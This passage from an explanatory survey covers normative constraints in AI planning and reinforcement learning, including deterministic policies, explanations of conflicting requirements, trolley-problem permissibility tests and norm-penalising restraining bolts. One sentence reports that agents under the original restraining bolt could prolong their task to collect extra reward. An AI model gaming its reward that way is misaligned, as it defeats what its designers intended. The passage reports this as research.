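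A simpler remedy is to require a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. In the example, the truck must then take the long route every time, at a cost of 10. This removes the random choice between routes, but the planner will still use the whole risk allowance when it can. If there were a third route with a cost of 8 and a 5% chance of a breach, the deterministic planner would choose it.

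Trevizan and colleagues note that deterministic policies can be useful where people need to understand and trust them, but they are harder to compute. A planner can find an optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of states if the policy may choose actions at random. Finding an optimal deterministic policy is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Requiring a deterministic policy also turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state.

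### Which requirements conflict?

If a planner reports only that no policy meets all the requirements, the user has to guess which one to give up. In *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024) developed a way to show which requirements conflict, assuming deterministic policies. The user lists the requirements, each either a minimum probability of achieving something or a maximum expected cost. The program finds every minimal conflict, which is a set of requirements that no policy can meet together but that some policy could meet if the user relaxed any one of them.

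In their example, an aircraft flies across a grid to an airport, and each move has a one-in-five chance of drifting to the left. The pilot wants to avoid a thunderstorm, avoid heavy traffic and arrive soon. No policy with an expected flight time of at most 3 has any chance of avoiding the storm, but raising the limit to 5 allows a chance of up to 0.752. Any policy with some chance of avoiding the storm has at most a 0.36 chance of avoiding the traffic. The pilot can see from these figures how much satisfying one preference would compromise the others, which a single recommended route would not show.

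The program tests combinations of requirements and uses each answer to skip others. A policy that meets one set also meets any looser set, and if no policy can meet a set, none can meet a stricter one. Each test is a mixed-integer program, solved with an adapted version of i-dual or its successor, i²-dual. Steinmetz and colleagues also tried computing all the best trade-offs first, so that each later question needs only a quick look-up. That could suit someone with many questions, but some problems had too many trade-offs to list.

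They proved that, for problems written in the usual compact form, testing one requirement is EXP-complete and testing two or more is NEXP-complete. Roughly, EXP contains the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time. Most researchers believe that NEXP contains harder problems. If the policy may choose actions at random, testing several requirements is no harder in this sense than testing one, so the extra difficulty comes from requiring the policy to be deterministic.

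Determinism mattered less in practice than the theory might suggest. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the best general method computed the full explanation for 497 of 1,047 test problems, and a version that allowed random choices did so for 609. The tests included a real company's problem of storing incoming components in racks, where the same method succeeded on 50 of 90 cases, all with six components or fewer.

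If the truck's dispatcher asked for an expected cost of at most 8 and a risk of at most 5%, she would learn that no deterministic policy on the two original routes meets both limits. It would then be up to her whether to accept a cost of 10 or a risk of 10%. The program can find conflicts only among the requirements she lists. Steinmetz and colleagues measured whether a computer could produce such explanations in time, but did not test them on people. They cite an earlier study in which similar explanations, for planning without uncertainty, helped users understand their options.

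## What do such constraints leave out?

All the methods described so far start from rules that somebody has chosen and written down. A machine could obey every rule and still act badly if the rules are poor, are vague about risk, or don't cover what to do after a breach, or if the planner's model omits something important.

### Deciding what is permissible

Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021) take the normative constraints as given. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) start from several moral theories and turn them into tests that a program can apply to a plan.

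They try the tests on two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him.

One plan is to push the man. In the model, the survival of the five has a value of 5 and their deaths −5, while the man's survival has a value of 1 and his death −1. Pushing him also has a value of −1, whatever the results.

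The deontological test checks whether any action in the plan is bad in itself. Pushing has a negative value, so the plan fails. The utilitarian test adds up the values of the facts in the final state and compares the total with the totals for every other final state the agent could have reached. Pushing gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the plan passes. The do-no-harm test checks whether the final state includes any harm the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of its actions. Without the push the man would be alive, so the plan fails.

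| Test | Moral information needed | Push the man | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A value for each action | Fails | Passes |
| Utilitarian | A value for each fact, all on one scale | Passes | Passes |
| Do-no-harm | Which facts are harms | Fails | Fails |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Which facts are harms, and the agent's goal | Fails | Passes |

The deontological test separates the two plans only because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0. If they had also given pushing a value of 0, the plan to push the man would have passed. The program applies a moral judgement that they made when they assigned these values.

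A partial answer is the test in the last row of the table, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. To apply it, the program removes the man's death from the effects of the plan and checks whether the five still survive. They do in the lever case, because the trolley is on the other track, but not in the footbridge case, because nothing stops the trolley. The program can therefore distinguish the plans morally by their causal structure, without needing a value for pushing.

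Someone still has to specify which facts count as harms and which principle to use, and a strict principle may rule out every plan. Lindner and colleagues also formalise a principle based on Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent it. No plan satisfies this principle in either trolley case.

The tests also differ in how much computation they need. The deontological test needs one pass through the plan. The do-no-harm test may require checking every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets. The utilitarian test is as hard as planning, because the program has to show that the agent could not have reached a better state.

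For many uses, a planner can do without a moral theory. If a road authority has banned dangerous goods from district C, the planner only has to obey the ban. The moral judgement then lies with the authority, which can at least be held to account for it. But this does not help in cases the authority did not foresee.

### Risk and time

A ban on dangerous goods is fairly easy to interpret when the outcomes of actions are certain, but it is much less clear what a moral rule requires when they are uncertain. In a 2020 call for doctoral students to join the Humanising Machine Intelligence project, ANU said there was "at present no sequential moral decision theory" to match the one used in AI. The AI theory, which underlies Markov decision processes and SSPs, specifies how an agent should choose now when outcomes are uncertain and it will have more choices to make later.

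The call is unsigned and does not name Thiébaux. Its questions also included how to formalise moral constraints and objectives for use in planners and learning systems, whether machines should meet higher standards than people in the same situation, and whether designers should aim for moral truth or give weight to disagreement.

The truck example shows why a theory of single actions isn't enough. If each trip has a 1% chance of a leak, every trip meets a limit of 5%, but the chance of at least one leak over a hundred trips is about 63%. A planner can limit the risk of each trip or the total risk of a hundred, but somebody has to decide which limit the duty not to endanger residents requires. It is also unclear whether the risks of the first ninety-nine trips matter when judging the hundredth.

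Lindner and colleagues supply a small part of the missing theory by judging whole plans. A utilitarian who judged each action separately would reject one that temporarily made things worse, even if it were necessary for the best final result. But their model contains no probabilities, so it provides no way to determine how much risk is too much.

Designers may also be unsure which moral theory is right. A planner for an SSP can assess each policy separately under several theories, but it then has to combine the verdicts. Adding them up requires an exchange rate, such as how many broken promises are as bad as one death, and a theory of duties may not provide one.

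The planner can instead compare the policies by the regret they could lead to, an approach the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. The planner considers each possible outcome of a policy and checks whether the agent, looking back, could defend its choice given what it knew at the time. A gamble that was worth taking is not regrettable just because it failed. The objections to a choice can be based on different moral theories, and the planner can look for the policy least likely to end in an outcome open to any objection.

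Suppose the truck is carrying urgent medicine to a patient who will die if it waits until morning. Leaving now will save the patient, but there is a 10% chance that a closed road will force the truck through C. Waiting is always open to objection under a theory concerned with welfare, while leaving is open to objection under a strict theory of duties only if the truck ends up in C. The planner sends the truck at once because leaving has a 10% chance of an objection and waiting has a 100% chance.

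That seems right, but the method counts a death and a forbidden detour as one objection each. If the patient had only a 5% chance of dying before morning, the same count would favour waiting. Most people would probably think that a bad reason to risk a life. A designer could give the death more weight, but would then have to decide how many detours equal a death, which the method was meant to avoid.

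### After a breach

Suppose the police divert the truck into C with the chemicals on board. The ban, G ¬(atC ∧ package), is then false for the whole trip, whether the truck leaves at once or parks beside a playground for an hour, so the formula gives no reason to prefer leaving.

Most people would want the truck to leave by the shortest road and report what had happened. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies once someone has broken another duty, like the duty to apologise. A designer can write the duty to report as a separate rule:

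G((atC ∧ package) → F reported)

If both rules are hard constraints, no plan satisfies them once the truck is in C. The planner that Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan described in 2018 can avoid this problem by giving each rule its own minimum probability, but the designer has to choose these numbers carefully. If the truck may enter C with the package on at most 5% of trips, the reporting rule holds on at least 95% of trips even if the truck never reports anything, because the rule applies only after a breach. Raising the reporting rule's minimum to 99% would still let a truck that breaches the first rule on 5% of trips leave one breach in five unreported. To ensure the truck reports every breach, the designer must require the reporting rule to hold with probability 1.

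A more basic problem is that no LTL formula faithfully represents an obligation, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan note in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). A formula describes what happens, whereas an obligation concerns what ought to happen and can be violated. They therefore use LTL to describe the violation and attach a penalty to it.

Emery Neufeld, a researcher at TU Wien, works on agents that learn by trial and error, without a model to plan with. One of Neufeld's earlier methods, a normative supervisor, corrects an agent's choice of action so that it complies with the norms. A common test is a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, although eating them earns points. Agents with the supervisor averaged 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game, according to results cited in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours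 with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026).

The later method adapts the restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original version gives an agent extra reward for satisfying LTL formulas. But an agent also satisfies a conditional rule whenever the rule does not apply, so it may prolong its task to collect more reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalized violations instead, but had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error.

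In the 2025 version, the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues proved that an agent that learns the best policy under these penalties minimizes violations of the top norm, then minimizes violations of each lower norm as far as the higher ones allow. This solves a problem with ordinary penalties, where the designer may not know how much the agent could gain from a violation.

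They tested it with a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crossed one. When the only norm was to avoid danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided a second, even though the path through the second offered more resources.

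Another test involved a contrary-to-duty obligation. If bandits attacked the merchant in a dangerous area, it had to give up its goods instead of fighting or running away. The merchant did so in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and again stayed out of the second. A third test added an exception to a ban on cutting wood. After 15 steps, the merchant could cut wood if it was carrying none. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and then went back to obeying the ban.

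These demonstrations are convincing, but they use a very small map. Calculating the penalties for the first test, which had only two norms, took about two and a half hours on a computer with 256 gigabytes of memory.

The 2026 paper replaces this calculation with a search over different penalties, and uses neural networks to handle larger problems. Neufeld and colleagues also abandon the strict ranking, which would keep a self-driving car in the garage if its top norm were to avoid collisions, because every journey risks one. They instead prefer a policy that breaks the top norm slightly more often if it breaks a lower norm much less often.

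In one of their Pac-Man tests, the player had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, was forbidden to eat ghosts, and had to stop for a turn after eating one. An agent trained without norms missed the required stop about 3.4 times per game. With the penalties, the same kind of agent missed it 0.003 times and ate about 1.1 ghosts per game, close to the one that the first norm required. It failed to eat a ghost in time in about 3% of games, down from 73% without the penalties.

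These results suggest that a machine can learn what to do after breaking a rule, at least in a game. However, the larger method lacks the 2025 guarantee because it searches only a sample of penalties and may miss the best ones. It also failed to produce good policies for conflicting norms when the agent had to learn from images of the game.

### Harms outside the model

Even a proof that a policy obeys every rule applies only to the planner's model. Suppose a school opens on the B route and nobody adds it to the model. The planner can still prove that the truck never carries chemicals through C, but the truck will drive past the school on every delivery. Raising the penalty or tightening the limit on risk would not help, because rules can't refer to a school that isn't in the model.

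A harm may also be included in the model but have no effect on how a plan is judged. Lindner and colleagues judge the consequences of a plan by its final state, so an injury that heals before the end does not count against the plan. They note that a modeller can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true afterwards. The modeller has to think to do this for each harm that matters.

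Learning agents have a similar problem. The restraining bolts rely on labels that mark which facts are true in each state, such as whether the player has just eaten a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues assume the labels are correct and warn that wrong ones could lead to undeserved or missed penalties. Even with correct labels, an agent may not recognise what a rule applies to. One set of norms allowed the player to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Agents that learned from images broke this rule about twice as often as similar agents that received the ghosts' details directly, because both colours become very pale when the ghosts are scared.

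The best defence of explicit models is that people can inspect them. Residents could notice that the school is missing from the list of places in the truck's model and ask for it to be added. Engineers could also stop the truck whenever its sensors contradict the model's predictions. But this check would catch an unexpected roadblock more readily than a harm the model cannot describe. Adding facts to the model also makes the planner's search harder.

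Agents built on language models depend much less on a list of facts and rules written in advance, because training and written guidance shape their conduct. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI says it wants its models to "exercise good judgment" when their instructions don't cover a situation, while still respecting what people intend and remaining under their supervision. Such an agent might recognise the danger to the school even if nobody had mentioned schools, but its designers could not prove beforehand that it would act on that danger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully meet the new guidance. The guidance may also help least in difficult cases, where judgment matters most. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that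 many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in such cases.
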